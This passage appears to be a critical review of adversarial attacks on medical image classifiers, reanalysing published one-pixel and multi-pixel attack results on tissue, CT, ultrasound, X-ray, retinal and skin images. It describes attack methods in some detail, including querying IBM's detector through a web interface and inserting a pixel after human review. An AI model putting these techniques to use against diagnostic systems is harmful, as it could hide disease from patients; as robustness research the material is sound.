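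All of this concerns convolutional networks and pixels changed in the model input. Resizing can weaken a change made earlier, in the source image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information from all the patches from the first layer on. Mixing a changed pixel with the rest of its patch could dilute its effect, but that effect can then spread to all the patches in the first layer. Morshed and colleagues list the specific weaknesses of transformers as a priority for future research.

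### An exhaustive search on line drawings

The propagation maps do not show whether a pixel that changed the network's output also covered up something relevant. This is hard to judge in a medical image, because no formula separates healthy from diseased. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) therefore simplified the task of estimating a surgical instrument's orientation in an image to classifying drawings of a straight line, in which every pixel was either on or off. Lines at an angle between 0° and 40° belonged to one class and all other lines to the other, so the correct answer was always known.

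They generated 15 datasets, with images from 16 × 16 to 80 × 80 pixels and angles in steps of 0.5°, 1° or 2°. For each dataset they trained five small convolutional networks on every image that the rules could produce. All 75 networks classified all their training images correctly. The researchers then flipped every pixel of every image, one at a time. For 64 × 64 images with steps of 0.5°, that meant 8,116 images with 4,096 pixels each, or about 33 million flips.

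Every network had vulnerable pixels, but only in images whose angle was close to 0° or 40°, where the class changes. The first-order account would predict this, since these images have small margins. Most of the vulnerable pixels lay away from the instrument. Flipping them did not make its orientation any harder to see, so the new label was the network's error. On a mammogram, the equivalent would be a changed pixel well away from the suspicious speck.

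Kügler and colleagues also found that a smaller share of flips succeeded in larger images, and interpreted this as better robustness. Morshed and colleagues similarly expect one-pixel attacks to work better at low resolution, where each pixel carries more of the content. But an attacker needs only one vulnerable pixel, and a larger image can have more of them even if a smaller share of flips succeeds. An 80 × 80 image has 25 times as many pixels as a 16 × 16 one, so if the share of successful flips fell tenfold, the number of vulnerable pixels per image would still more than double.

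These drawings also had completely blank backgrounds. The training images contained no stray dots, so the networks were never trained to ignore them, whereas real scans are full of noise and texture. The study shows that a network with perfect accuracy on its task can react to irrelevant pixels, but the study's success rates do not apply to hospital images.

### Whether medical images are more vulnerable than photographs

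Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, argued that diagnostic networks are easier to fool than networks for photographs. They attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for retinal images, chest X-rays and skin lesions with full access to the gradients. One of their attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats small FGSM-like steps and trims the total change to the allowed size. With changes limited to 1/255 per pixel, PGD cut accuracy on all three tasks from between 87.62% and 93.99% to below 0.5%. They cite a study in which attacks on photograph classifiers generally needed more than 8/255.

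That comparison is uneven because the attacks on photographs were targeted, while those on medical images were untargeted. The medical results suggest that the number of classes also matters. Under an FGSM limit of 0.3/255, accuracy on chest X-rays was 16.26% with two classes and 3.01% with four, although the four-class model was also less accurate before the attack. An untargeted attack on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, might need a perturbation far smaller than 8/255.

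Ma and colleagues offered two explanations. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels where the gradient is large, highlighted a much larger area in some medical images than in photographs, perhaps because of the medical images' rich biological texture. The loss also rose far more steeply when they moved medical images in two adversarial directions than when they did the same with photographs. They attributed this mainly to using networks that are too large for fairly simple medical tasks. However, they used only ResNet-50, so they did not test whether the loss would rise less steeply with a smaller network.

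Dense attacks also changed which regions the networks relied on. In a photograph of a cat, the most influential region moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In the medical examples, it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. This resembles the result for line drawings, but the attacks by Ma and colleagues changed pixels all over the image, so they don't show where changing a single pixel would work. Similarly, the loss can be steep along a dense direction even if no single pixel matters much, because the steepness reflects the combined effect of thousands of pixels.

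Later studies disagree about how network size affects robustness. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compared medical networks of different sizes and found the smaller ones more robust. In its visualisations, images lay closer to the decision boundary in the larger networks. *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (2022), a replication study, reached the opposite conclusion. Large network size is therefore not enough to explain the vulnerability.

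Training choices also matter. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* used transfer attacks, which rely on a substitute network, to compare networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks that started from random weights. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a diseased image scores higher than a healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the results below, the victim and substitute had the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights.

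| Images | Pretrained, no attack | Pretrained, attacked | Random start, no attack | Random start, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Lymph node tissue | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Pretraining made attacks transfer much better on retinal images and chest X-rays, where it also improved diagnosis. On tissue images it brought no benefit, and attacks transferred less well. The researchers suggest that pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, which brings their decision boundaries closer together. Pretraining may make two networks alike without making either one more sensitive. In reply to Ma and colleagues, the researchers also argue that medical systems may not be very easy to attack, because without access to the victim's gradients, changes became visible before the attacks reached high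 success rates. This limits the practical threat but does not contradict the white-box results.

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, made a more even comparison. They used two-class tasks from seven radiology datasets and four collections of everyday images or digits, with equal training-set sizes and the same six convolutional networks. For each dataset they estimated the "label sharpness":

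K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖₂

K is a maximum over pairs of images. Since the labels are 0 and 1, it equals one divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. K was typically about 2.5 times as high in the medical datasets. This makes sense because a small tumour can change a breast scan's label from healthy to cancerous while most of the image stays the same.

Konz and Mazurowski also proved that, with enough training data, a lower bound on the average change needed to fool a network scales with 1/K, where K is the dataset's label sharpness. The guarantee is therefore weaker for sharper datasets, although the actual change needed may be larger than the bound. In their FGSM tests, performance fell more on datasets with sharper labels, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70 at 2/255 and from 0.18 to 0.58 at 8/255, depending on the network. They caution that they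 could not rule out the influence of other differences between the datasets.

If label sharpness is part of the cause, some of the fragility comes from the diagnostic task, whatever network a developer chooses. The same attack budget then covers a larger part of the distance between a healthy and a diseased image than of the distance between a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry. This is a reason not to copy a budget from photographs. But the measure compares whole images and the tests used dense changes, so the study does not show that diagnostic networks are more vulnerable to a single pixel. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a paper on malaria microscopy, cites Dong and colleagues for the broader view that standardised medical images may be more susceptible than photographs.

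### Useful features that people cannot see

A network's sensitivity to tiny changes can come from patterns that help it classify images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, looked for such patterns in five collections of small medical images from MedMNIST. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct class, and non-robust if a tiny adversarial change makes it correlate with a different class. People generally cannot recognise these features, which look like noise.

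To isolate the features that an attack changes, Mouton and colleagues trained a convolutional network in the ordinary way and took the training images it classified correctly. They gave each image a random target class and altered it, by at most 4/255 per pixel, until the network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class. To a specialist, the new images would look like the originals with the wrong labels. A second network, trained from scratch on these images alone, could learn the correct classes only from the features the attack had changed.

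The second network then classified the unaltered test images. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 59.24% on tissue images with nine classes, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The fragile patterns therefore carried real information about the diagnosis, at least within these collections.

Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images as well as clean ones, to make it rely less on non-robust features. Balanced accuracy on unmodified images fell from 88.55% to 76.08% for tissue and from 82.90% to 72.60% for retinal scans. But on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded versions of the same test images, it rose from 24.89% to 45.78% for tissue and from 27.72% to 60.90% for retinal scans. Under a strong dense attack, the ordinary networks failed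 almost completely, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 57% and 74%.

The loss of accuracy may depend on how the network is trained. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* found no significant difference in AUC between ordinary and adversarially trained chest X-ray models when the training set was large and the network normalised clean and attacked images separately. Mouton and colleagues used only 32 × 32 pixel images. They expect similar results at higher resolutions and for vision transformers but have not tested either.

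Their definition of a non-robust feature also assumes a dense change. A faint pattern spread over the whole image might flip when every pixel changes by 4/255 but barely change when one pixel turns white. Repeating the relabelling experiment with images altered by successful one-pixel attacks could settle whether these attacks exploit non-robust features too. If a network trained on those images classified clean ones better than chance, the altered pixels would carry some of the same useful information. Otherwise, one-pixel attacks would more likely be exploiting accidental reactions to unusual inputs, like the stray dots in the line drawings.

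## One-pixel experiments on microscopy, CT and ultrasound images

The results of one-pixel attacks on diagnostic images vary widely. The published success rate on images of breast tumour tissue is 91%. On CT scans of lung nodules, the attack lowered the accuracy of three networks by at most three percentage points. The results of a breast ultrasound study fall in between. Part of the variation comes from differences in how the researchers measured the attack's effect.

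### The attack on IBM's mitosis detector

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked IBM's MAX breast cancer detector, which the JAMK group later reused for its colour-matched attack. The images came from TUPAC16, a 2016 competition on using digitised microscope slides to assess how fast breast tumours grow. IBM's own script cut the slides into tiles of 64 × 64 pixels and marked each as "mitosis" or "normal" according to the competition's labels. The researchers submitted tiles to the detector through a web interface and saw only a score for each, from 0 for normal to 1 for mitosis.

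Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked only tiles that the detector classified confidently, discarding mitosis tiles that scored below 0.9 and normal tiles that scored above 0.1. They also capped the computing time at five days. These limits left 5,343 mitosis tiles and 80,725 normal ones. They mention in their later paper that the detector was also trained on TUPAC16, so some of the attacked tiles may have been among its training images.

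The search used differential evolution with a population of 200 and at most 100 generations. To spread the first candidates evenly, the researchers divided the range of each coordinate and colour value into equal intervals and sampled from every interval. New candidates started from the best pixel found so far. Searches that got under way ran for about 40 generations on average, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 queries per tile. In one example, the best initial pixel lowered a mitosis tile's score to almost 0.5. The score fell below 0.1 within a few generations and ended at 0.03.

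Many searches never got going, because the program stopped as soon as all its candidates had nearly the same effect:

standard deviation of the scores ≤ 0.01 × mean of the scores

This happened immediately for 1,594 mitosis tiles, whose scores changed by only 0.06 on average. Korpihalkola and colleagues classed these searches as failures but left them out of the success rate. Scores fell below 0.5 for 3,407 of the remaining 3,749 tiles, which gives the published success rate of 91%. The rate is 64% when all 5,343 tiles are counted. Under a stricter test, a score below 0.05, the attack succeeded on 895 tiles, which is 24% as published and 17% of all tiles.

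The omitted searches are unlikely to include any successes. With 200 candidates and a mean score near 0.96, one pixel that lowered the score by more than about 0.14 would have raised the standard deviation enough to keep the search going. But those searches tried little more than their first 200 candidates, so some of the 1,594 tiles may still have had a vulnerable pixel. The researchers report that a lower tolerance did not produce more successes.

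The success rate for normal tiles depends heavily on the denominator. The program stopped at once on 80,520 of the 80,725 tiles, leaving 205. The paper reports that 173 of these crossed 0.5, a success rate of 84%. Those 173 are 0.2% of all normal tiles.

Even the figure of 173 successes is doubtful, because the paper gives a median score of 0.31 after the attack for the same 205 tiles. At least 103 tiles must then have scored 0.31 or less, so at most 102 can have crossed 0.5. The published scores would fit much better with 32 successes and 173 failures, and the researchers may have swapped the two numbers. The mitosis results don't have this contradiction, because their median score after the attack was 0.14.

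### Why hiding a mitosis was easier

Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the network learned to recognise mitosis by large dark blobs, which a single pixel cannot create. The starting scores suggest another reason. If the detector computes its score from a raw output z in the usual way, as s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0. The average score for mitosis tiles, 0.96, corresponds to z = 3.2. In the random sample of normal tiles that the group attacked in 2021, the median score was 0.00001, or z = −11.5. An attacker would therefore have had to move the raw output more than three times as far to create a false finding as to hide a real one.

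The 205 normal tiles on which the search continued had an average score of 0.048 before the attack, or a z of about −3, while 99% of the normal tiles in the 2021 sample scored below 0.0074. The published 84% therefore applies to tiles that were already much closer to the threshold than a typical normal tile.

An attacker can choose among the many tiles in a slide, though. If one normal tile in 500, or even one in 2,500, is vulnerable, a large slide may well contain several vulnerable tiles. The abstract describes the attack as reversing the diagnosis of a whole slide, but the experiment changed the labels of separate tiles. Hiding or adding one mitosis does not necessarily change the overall assessment of a tumour.

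### A small count and a bright dot

In 2,214 of the attacks on mitosis tiles, the final pixel was pure yellow, with red and green at 255 and blue at 0. In another 122 it was pure white, and in the rest it was yellow with slightly more blue. These pixels are easy to see on reddish tissue, even though one pixel is the smallest change an L0 budget allows. Korpihalkola and colleagues concede that the pixel is visible, but point out that an attacker could insert it just before the automatic analysis, after any person has looked at the slide.

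Their colour-matched attack of 2021 shows roughly how much the 2020 attack's success depended on bright colour. On the same detector and equally clear mitosis tiles, it succeeded only 10% to 20% of the time. It could make about 31,500 queries per tile, compared with 20,200 in 2020, so fewer queries cannot explain the lower rate. The penalty on visible colours is the most likely cause, although the 2021 search also had fewer generations to refine a promising pixel.

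The failure in 2021 to flip any of the 2,849 normal tiles is less informative. At the first experiment's rate of 0.2%, about six would have crossed the threshold. If the true count in 2020 was 32 rather than 173, the expected number is about one, and finding none would not be surprising.

### Lung nodules on CT

In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020) trained three convolutional networks to predict whether a lung nodule, a small spot on a chest scan, was malignant. They used a subset of cases from the National Lung Screening Trial. They then compared how a one-pixel attack and the dense attack FGSM affected the networks' accuracy.

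| Network | No attack | One pixel | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 72.15% | 46.4% |
| Second | 75.5% | 73% | 39.24% |
| Third | 76% | 73% | 39.71% |

Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, summarise these results as a loss of 2–3% for the one-pixel attack and 36% for FGSM. The one-pixel range matches the original results if the losses are in percentage points. The FGSM figure is right for two of the networks, but the first network lost only 28.7 points.

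Loss of accuracy differs from attack success rate because an attack cannot create an error on an image that the network already misclassifies, and these networks misclassified about a quarter of the images. Assuming that the one-pixel attack turned no wrong answers into right ones, it caused errors on between 3.3% and 3.9% of the images that the networks had classified correctly. Under the same assumption, FGSM caused errors on between 38% and 48% of them.

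These percentages probably come from a small number of images. Almost all of them, including the accuracies that Paul and colleagues report after adding defences, correspond to whole numbers of images out of 237. If the test set had 237 images, the one-pixel attack changed six or seven answers per network, and a somewhat better search could have doubled that rate by finding another seven vulnerable images.

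The contrast with FGSM shows that a network can be very sensitive to a dense change but barely affected by the single-pixel changes an attacker tries. This would be expected if the network's gradient is spread over many pixels. However, FGSM used the gradient and the one-pixel attack did not, which may explain part of the difference.

CT scans don't seem to protect a network in general, either. Apostolidis and Papakostas tested digital watermarks, which hide a patient's data in an image by altering a small region of it, on chest X-rays, brain MRI and chest CT, with three networks for each. Accuracy fell most on CT, by almost 50%. This surprised them, because they had expected the CT task, with only two classes, to be the most robust. A watermark alters many more pixels than one, and the scans were of suspected COVID-19, not nodules. But the result makes it harder to explain the lung nodule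 figures by the type of scan alone.

### Breast ultrasound and the black pixel

In *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*, Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-50 network on BUSI, a public collection of breast ultrasound images. They changed the images either with the usual one-pixel attack or by setting a single pixel to black, to imitate an equipment fault. They counted the network as fooled if it classified an image correctly before the change and incorrectly afterwards.

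The attack fooled the classifier on 17 test images, and the black pixel fooled it on 29. A perfect search would have done at least as well as the black pixel, because black is one of the values that a one-pixel attack may use. The attack therefore missed at least 12 vulnerable images, unless the predictions varied from one run to the next. This shows directly, on medical images, that a one-pixel success rate can be too low because the search was too weak.

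Morshed and colleagues list a fall in accuracy from 88% to 69% in an entry that covers both the blackout and a software library for attacks. Judging by the error counts, the blackout probably caused the fall. If Huang and colleagues kept a fifth of BUSI's 780 images for testing, the test set had 156. The blackout's 29 new errors would then lower accuracy by 18.6 points, close to the listed 19, while the attack's 17 would lower it by only 10.9 points, to about 77%. The size of the test set is an assumption, but it makes the two sources consistent.

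How much we can learn about faulty equipment from the 29 errors depends on how the testers chose the black pixel's position. A detector element can fail anywhere, not only where a black pixel would do the most harm. If testers try many positions and count an image as fooled when any of them works, they are running an attack with the colour fixed at black. The risk from a random fault is the share of positions that change the diagnosis, which can be tiny even when most images have at least one such position.

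Huang and colleagues also measured how uncertain the network was. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network many times and switches off a different random set of its units each time. If the runs agree, the network's answer does not depend much on any particular units. One of their measures, mutual information, captures the disagreement between runs:

MI = H(p̄) − average of H(pₜ)

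Here pₜ is the set of class scores in run t, p̄ is the average over all runs, and H is entropy, which is highest when the classes have equal scores. If every run gives a disease score of 0.6, the prediction is uncertain but the runs agree, so MI is zero. If half the runs give 0.95 and the other half 0.25, the average is still 0.6, but MI rises to about 0.42 bits. Researchers treat such disagreement between runs as a sign that the model has not learned enough about such images. The highest average class score, which Huang and colleagues also recorded, reflects ambiguity in the image itself.

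Uncertainty rose on every measure after the pixel changed, whether or not the attack succeeded. Images on which the attack succeeded also had higher uncertainty than the others before they were altered. This fits the margin-based account and suggests that a hospital could identify many of the vulnerable images in advance.

In some small regions of the images, however, a black pixel changed the diagnosis and also increased the network's confidence. A safeguard that sent only uncertain cases to a radiologist would miss these errors. Huang and colleagues regard the regions as high-risk weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

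### What could account for the spread

The results are easier to compare as a share of the images each network originally classified correctly. The ultrasound rates assume the test set of 156 images and an initial accuracy of 88%.

| Images and change | Published result | Share of correct images changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue tiles, disease-to-normal | 91% success | 64% |
| Tissue tiles, normal-to-disease | 84% success | 0.2% or less |
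| Lung nodules, one-pixel attack | 2.5 to 3 points of accuracy | 3% to 4% |
| Breast ultrasound, one-pixel attack | 17 images | about 12% |
| Breast ultrasound, black pixel | 29 images | about 21% |

The direction of the error makes the largest difference, even within a single study. With the classes pooled, the attack changed the classification of about 4% of the 86,068 tissue tiles, much the same as for the lung nodules. An accuracy figure also pools the classes. The lung networks could have been nearly immune to false findings and quite vulnerable to hidden findings, and the overall loss would still be three points. Separate rates for malignant and benign nodules would show whether this was the case.

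Differences in confidence do not explain why the rate for mitosis tiles in the table was so high. Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked only tiles that the detector classified with confidence, which should have made their task harder. The lung networks were right only about three times in four, so many of their scores probably lay close to the threshold, yet their classifications changed less often.

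The 12 missed ultrasound images show that search effort matters, but the size of its effect elsewhere is unknown. The lung and ultrasound rates and the 64% are all lower limits, so a longer search could narrow or widen the gaps between them.

Image size is a plausible cause. One pixel makes up 1/4,096 of a tissue tile, about 12 times its share of a 224 × 224 image, and the smaller image also gives the search fewer positions to cover. But the tissue, network and diagnostic task also differ between studies, so these experiments cannot isolate the effect of size. Doing so would require training the same kind of network on one set of images at several resolutions and attacking each version equally hard.

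The effect of the victim model is only slightly easier to assess. The MAX detector is a modified ResNet-50 and the ultrasound classifier is a ResNet-50, so the name of the architecture does not predict the result. One-pixel attacks reduced the performance of the three lung networks by almost the same amount, although their losses under FGSM differed by more than seven points. In the watermark experiments, which used the same images and changes for each network, the small MobileNetV2 generally lost accuracy sooner than two larger DenseNets. No comparable test covers one-pixel attacks across these three kinds of image. Repeating the existing experiments under common settings would be laborious, because Morshed and colleagues found complete code for only two of the 32 studies they reviewed.

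## Multi-pixel experiments on X-ray, skin and retinal images

Changing several pixels should fool a classifier more often than changing one, as it did on CIFAR-10 photographs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023), Tsai, Lin and Lee tested whether the same was true of medical images. The study also introduced cosine similarity for images with several diagnoses.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on five public collections and resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels. The differential evolution search used the same population size and round limit for every pixel budget. In most experiments they ran 100 attacks per class. They tried two- and three-pixel attacks on three greyscale collections, but only one-pixel attacks on the skin images and a large multi-label set of chest X-rays.

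### One, two and three pixels on greyscale scans

The smallest of the three greyscale collections contains 5,856 chest X-rays, labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". Another contains 109,309 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Each scan is either normal or shows abnormal new blood vessels (choroidal neovascularisation), swelling from leaked fluid (diabetic macular oedema) or small deposits under the retina (drusen). The third contains chest X-rays of healthy people, COVID-19 patients and patients with other pneumonia. The researchers attacked its whole test set of 100 normal, 200 COVID-19 and 100 pneumonia images.

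| Images and direction | One pixel | Two pixels | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, normal to pneumonia | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia to normal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retina, normal to any disease | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Retina, new blood vessels to normal | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Retina, macular oedema to normal | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Retina, drusen to normal | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| COVID-19 set, normal to any disease | 21% | 23% | 22% |
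| COVID-19 set, pneumonia to normal | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| COVID-19 set, COVID-19 to normal | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |

Extra pixels helped very little. The whole-number percentages suggest that Tsai, Lin and Lee made 100 attempts on each retinal disease. If so, they hid a disease in 10 of 700 attempts with one pixel, 12 with two and 14 with three, and created a false finding in 147, 155 and 161 of 300 attempts. The rates for hiding COVID-19 correspond to three, four and five images out of 200. They report that success correlated positively with the number of changed pixels on normal X-rays and retinal scans, but they used only six or seven images per collection to calculate this.

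Some rates fell as the pixel budget grew. When the researchers repeated the COVID-19 experiment on another network, DenseNet-121, the rate of false findings fell from 18% with one pixel to 17% and then to 16% with three. A perfect search would never do worse with more pixels, because it could leave the extra ones unchanged. The three-pixel search must have missed at least two images that the one-pixel search had flipped. It used the same population to search a much larger set of possible changes. The small gains in the table may therefore reflect a weak search as much as robust networks.

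On diseased images, DenseNet-121 gave much the same results as ResNet-50. The attack hid pneumonia in 4%, 6% and 7% of attempts and COVID-19 in 1%, 1.5% and 2%. On both networks, creating a false finding was easier than hiding a real one. The comparison is weak evidence for Tsai, Lin and Lee's suggestion that a larger model such as DenseNet-121 may be more susceptible in some circumstances. The two networks' results never differ by more than six images in 100, and DenseNet-121 has more layers than ResNet-50 but only about a third as many parameters.

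The researchers also averaged the confidence score of the new class over the successful images. For COVID-19 images relabelled as normal, this average fell from 0.720 with two pixels to 0.653 with three. The drop surprised them, and they guessed that the newly vulnerable images were harder to attack. One borderline image can account for the whole drop, which supports their guess. If the four earlier successes kept their scores, the fifth image must have scored about 0.39 for "normal", just enough to be the highest score among three classes.

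### Images misclassified before the attack

The pneumonia classifier was poorly suited to this test. Before any attack, it labelled every pneumonia X-ray correctly but mislabelled 35% of the normal ones as pneumonia. Tsai, Lin and Lee count an attack as successful if the resulting label differs from the original label, but do not state whether they first removed the images that the network had misclassified.

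The 64% figure depends on which images were attacked and how existing errors were counted. If only correctly classified images were attacked, 64% is the true success rate. If 100 normal images were drawn at random and existing errors counted as successes, about 35 of the 64 successes were errors before the attack, and the pixel changed the classification of only about 29 of the other 65 images, or 45%. If existing errors counted as failures, the pixel changed the classification of nearly all of those 65.

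Their COVID-19 results make the second possibility less likely. That network recognised 95 of the 100 normal test images, and 90% of its "normal" labels were right, so it labelled 105 or 106 images normal, of which ten or eleven were diseased. If the researchers had counted these errors as successful attacks, they would have reported at least ten cases of hidden disease, but they reported seven with one pixel and nine with two or three. The pneumonia test set also contained about 200 correctly classified normal X-rays, enough for 100 attacks. The 64% is probably a rate for correctly classified images, but this isn't certain from the paper.

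The same confusion can arise with *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of how attacks transfer between medical imaging models, which measures success as the percentage of inputs that a model misclassifies after the change. By that measure, an attack on the pneumonia classifier would have a 35% success rate on normal images even if the attacker changed nothing.

The retinal result is more reliable. That network's recall for normal scans rounded to 100%, so hardly any existing errors could have been counted as successful attacks. Changing one pixel made the network classify about 62 of 100 healthy retinas as diseased.

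### Hidden and false findings

In all three greyscale collections, the attack created false findings far more often than it hid real ones. A physician the researchers interviewed thought only hidden findings were likely to affect a diagnosis, so the highest rates in the table are for the less dangerous kind of error.

Part of the gap comes from how the experiment defined success. On the retinal and COVID-19 images, the attacks on normal images were untargeted, so any disease label counted as a success. The attacks on diseased images were targeted at "normal", so changing the label from drusen to macular oedema counted as a failure. But the gap was widest for the pneumonia classifier, which has only two classes, so the two kinds of attack are identical.

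A bias towards pneumonia better explains the result for that classifier. Nearly three quarters of the collection shows pneumonia, and the network learned to predict it in uncertain cases. Many normal images must have had scores close to the threshold, where a small change is enough to flip the prediction, while the pneumonia images probably lay far on the other side. The retinal network had no such bias. Normal scans were its largest class, at 47% of the collection, and it recognised them almost perfectly. Perhaps one odd pixel on a healthy retina resembles a small lesion, whereas one pixel cannot erase a lesion that spans many. Nobody has tested this, and on IBM's mitosis detector it was much easier to hide findings than to create false ones. The easier direction seems to depend on the model attacked and the task, so a study that reports only one direction can give a misleading picture of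 both.

The 0% results are also uncertain. With no successes in 100 attempts, this search could still have a true success rate of about 3%. A caption under one of the example images describes a one-pixel attack that changed the prediction from pneumonia to normal, which contradicts the 0% in the results. A stronger attack might also succeed where differential evolution fails. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains that the current standard test for pixel budgets on photographs is sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble that runs two gradient attacks and Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On networks trained to resist sparse attacks, one attack left 75–84% of images unbroken, while Sparse-RS left only 35–61%.

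For one greyscale pixel, an exhaustive search of 100 pneumonia images, about 15 days' work at 1,000 queries a second, would settle the matter.

### The missing test with random pixels

Tsai, Lin and Lee argue that a one-pixel adversarial image could arise by accident, from a faulty instrument or a processing mistake. They describe no control measuring how often a random pixel change alters the diagnosis, which they would need to support this claim. Their success rates come from a search for the worst pixel, so those rates overstate the risk from accidental changes.

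They could have obtained a rough control without further runs, because the search begins with 100 random candidates. The share of these that changed the label would estimate the risk from a random fault, and the share of images that changed label before the first mutation would show how much evolution added. If most of the 64 normal X-rays changed label in that first round, the network is simply sensitive to stray pixels. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* includes a comparable control for dense attacks. It plots how often a single crafted pattern, added to every image, fools the network on skin, retinal and chest images, alongside the results for random patterns of the same size.

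### Skin lesions and a class with few images

The skin collection has 10,015 colour images of lesions in seven classes. Tsai, Lin and Lee grouped the benign lesions as "normal" and attacked images from every class by changing one pixel, counting any wrong label as a success.

| Class | Group | Recall before attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma | Normal | 35% | 80% |
| Benign keratosis | Normal | 61% | 41% |
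| Melanocytic naevi (moles) | Normal | 95% | 4% |
| Actinic keratoses | Disease | 62% | 41% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Disease | 74% | 32% |
| Melanoma | Disease | 56% | 16% |
| Vascular lesions | Disease | 75% | 10% |

The highest rate, 80%, is also the least reliable. The whole collection contains only 115 dermatofibromas, which are harmless skin lumps, and a fifth of them, 23, were test images. At a recall of 35%, the network recognised about eight of those. The researchers acknowledge that some classes had too few images for 100 different attacks, so they must have attacked the same dermatofibromas repeatedly. The 80% therefore reflects both the share of images that are vulnerable and the chance that a repeated search succeeds on the same image. Even without the repetition, eight images are too few for a precise estimate.

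The paper's conclusion about which error is easier to cause also depends on dermatofibromas. The attack made the classifier label normal lesions as diseased in 83 of 300 attempts (28%) and diseased lesions as normal in 61 of 400 (15%). The researchers conclude from the counts of 83 and 61 that false findings are easier to create. But 60 of the 83 false findings came from dermatofibromas. Without them, the attack produced false findings in only 23 of 200 attempts (11.5%), a lower rate than for diseased lesions labeled as normal, which reverses the conclusion.

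Moles make up 67% of the collection, and the network recognised 95% of them. They were the hardest class to attack, and "mole" was the most common wrong label for vascular lesions, melanomas and benign keratoses. This fits the idea that a disturbed network defaults to the most common label in its training data. The melanoma result is the most clinically concerning. Of the 16 successful attacks on melanoma images, 11 produced the label "mole" and four "benign keratosis", so changing one pixel made the network label a melanoma as benign in 15 of 100 attempts.

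### Success as any change of label

The study's highest success rates come from a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 disease labels. Altering one pixel changed the output for 95% of normal images and for 85% to 94% of images showing one of four findings. However, an attack counted as successful if any of the 14 scores crossed its threshold in either direction. If an altered pixel had a 10% chance of pushing any one score across its threshold, and the scores behaved independently, it would change at least one of the 14 labels 77% of the time.

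The successes on diseased images can be sorted by what happened to the original finding, with 100 attempts in each row.

| Original finding | Any change | All findings gone | Replaced by others | Kept, with others added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 85 | 54 | 7 | 24 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 94 | 44 | 27 | 23 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 87 | 30 | 20 | 37 |
| Nodule | 91 | 28 | 27 | 36 |

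In 120 of the 357 successes, the classifier still reported the correct disease but added another. It dropped the original finding in 237 of 400 attempts (59%) and labelled the image "normal" in 156 (39%). Both rates are still much higher than in the other three greyscale collections.

Here, 39% of attempts to turn diseased images into normal ones succeeded, compared with 95% of attempts in the other direction, so false findings were easier to produce than hidden ones, as in the other greyscale experiments. The researchers concluded the opposite because they compared the number of successful changes, 156 against 95, even though they had attacked four times as many diseased images as normal ones.

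The network's training helps explain why both rates are so high. Tsai, Lin and Lee left out all the normal images because the network could otherwise have learned to call everything normal and been right about 94% of the time. Every training image showed at least one disease, so the network never learned what a healthy chest looks like. It could report "normal" only when all 14 scores stayed below 0.5. A hospital would have little use for such a classifier, and its fragility is poor evidence about classifiers whose training included healthy patients.

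The paper concludes that nearly all types of medical image datasets can be turned into adversarial images with one pixel. This is correct in the weak sense that every collection contained some vulnerable images. The abstract makes the stronger claim that medical images had difficulty surviving the attacks. That describes the multi-label X-rays and the normal images in two other collections, but in the multi-class greyscale tests, 690 of 700 attacks on diseased images failed with one pixel and 686 failed with three. The paper also gives average success rates of 19% for greyscale and 25% for colour. Its only colour collection is the skin images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of colour from that of the diagnostic task. The 25% figure also doesn't match the seven published skin rates, which average 32%.

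### The same images at two sizes

Tsai and Lin (2024), in *Medical images under tampering*, returned to the one-pixel attack and compared small images with full-sized ones. They used two collections of colour images, one of skin lesions and one of colorectal tissue, each at 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 pixels. The network was again ResNet-50 and the search settings were the same. This design comes close to isolating the effect of image size.

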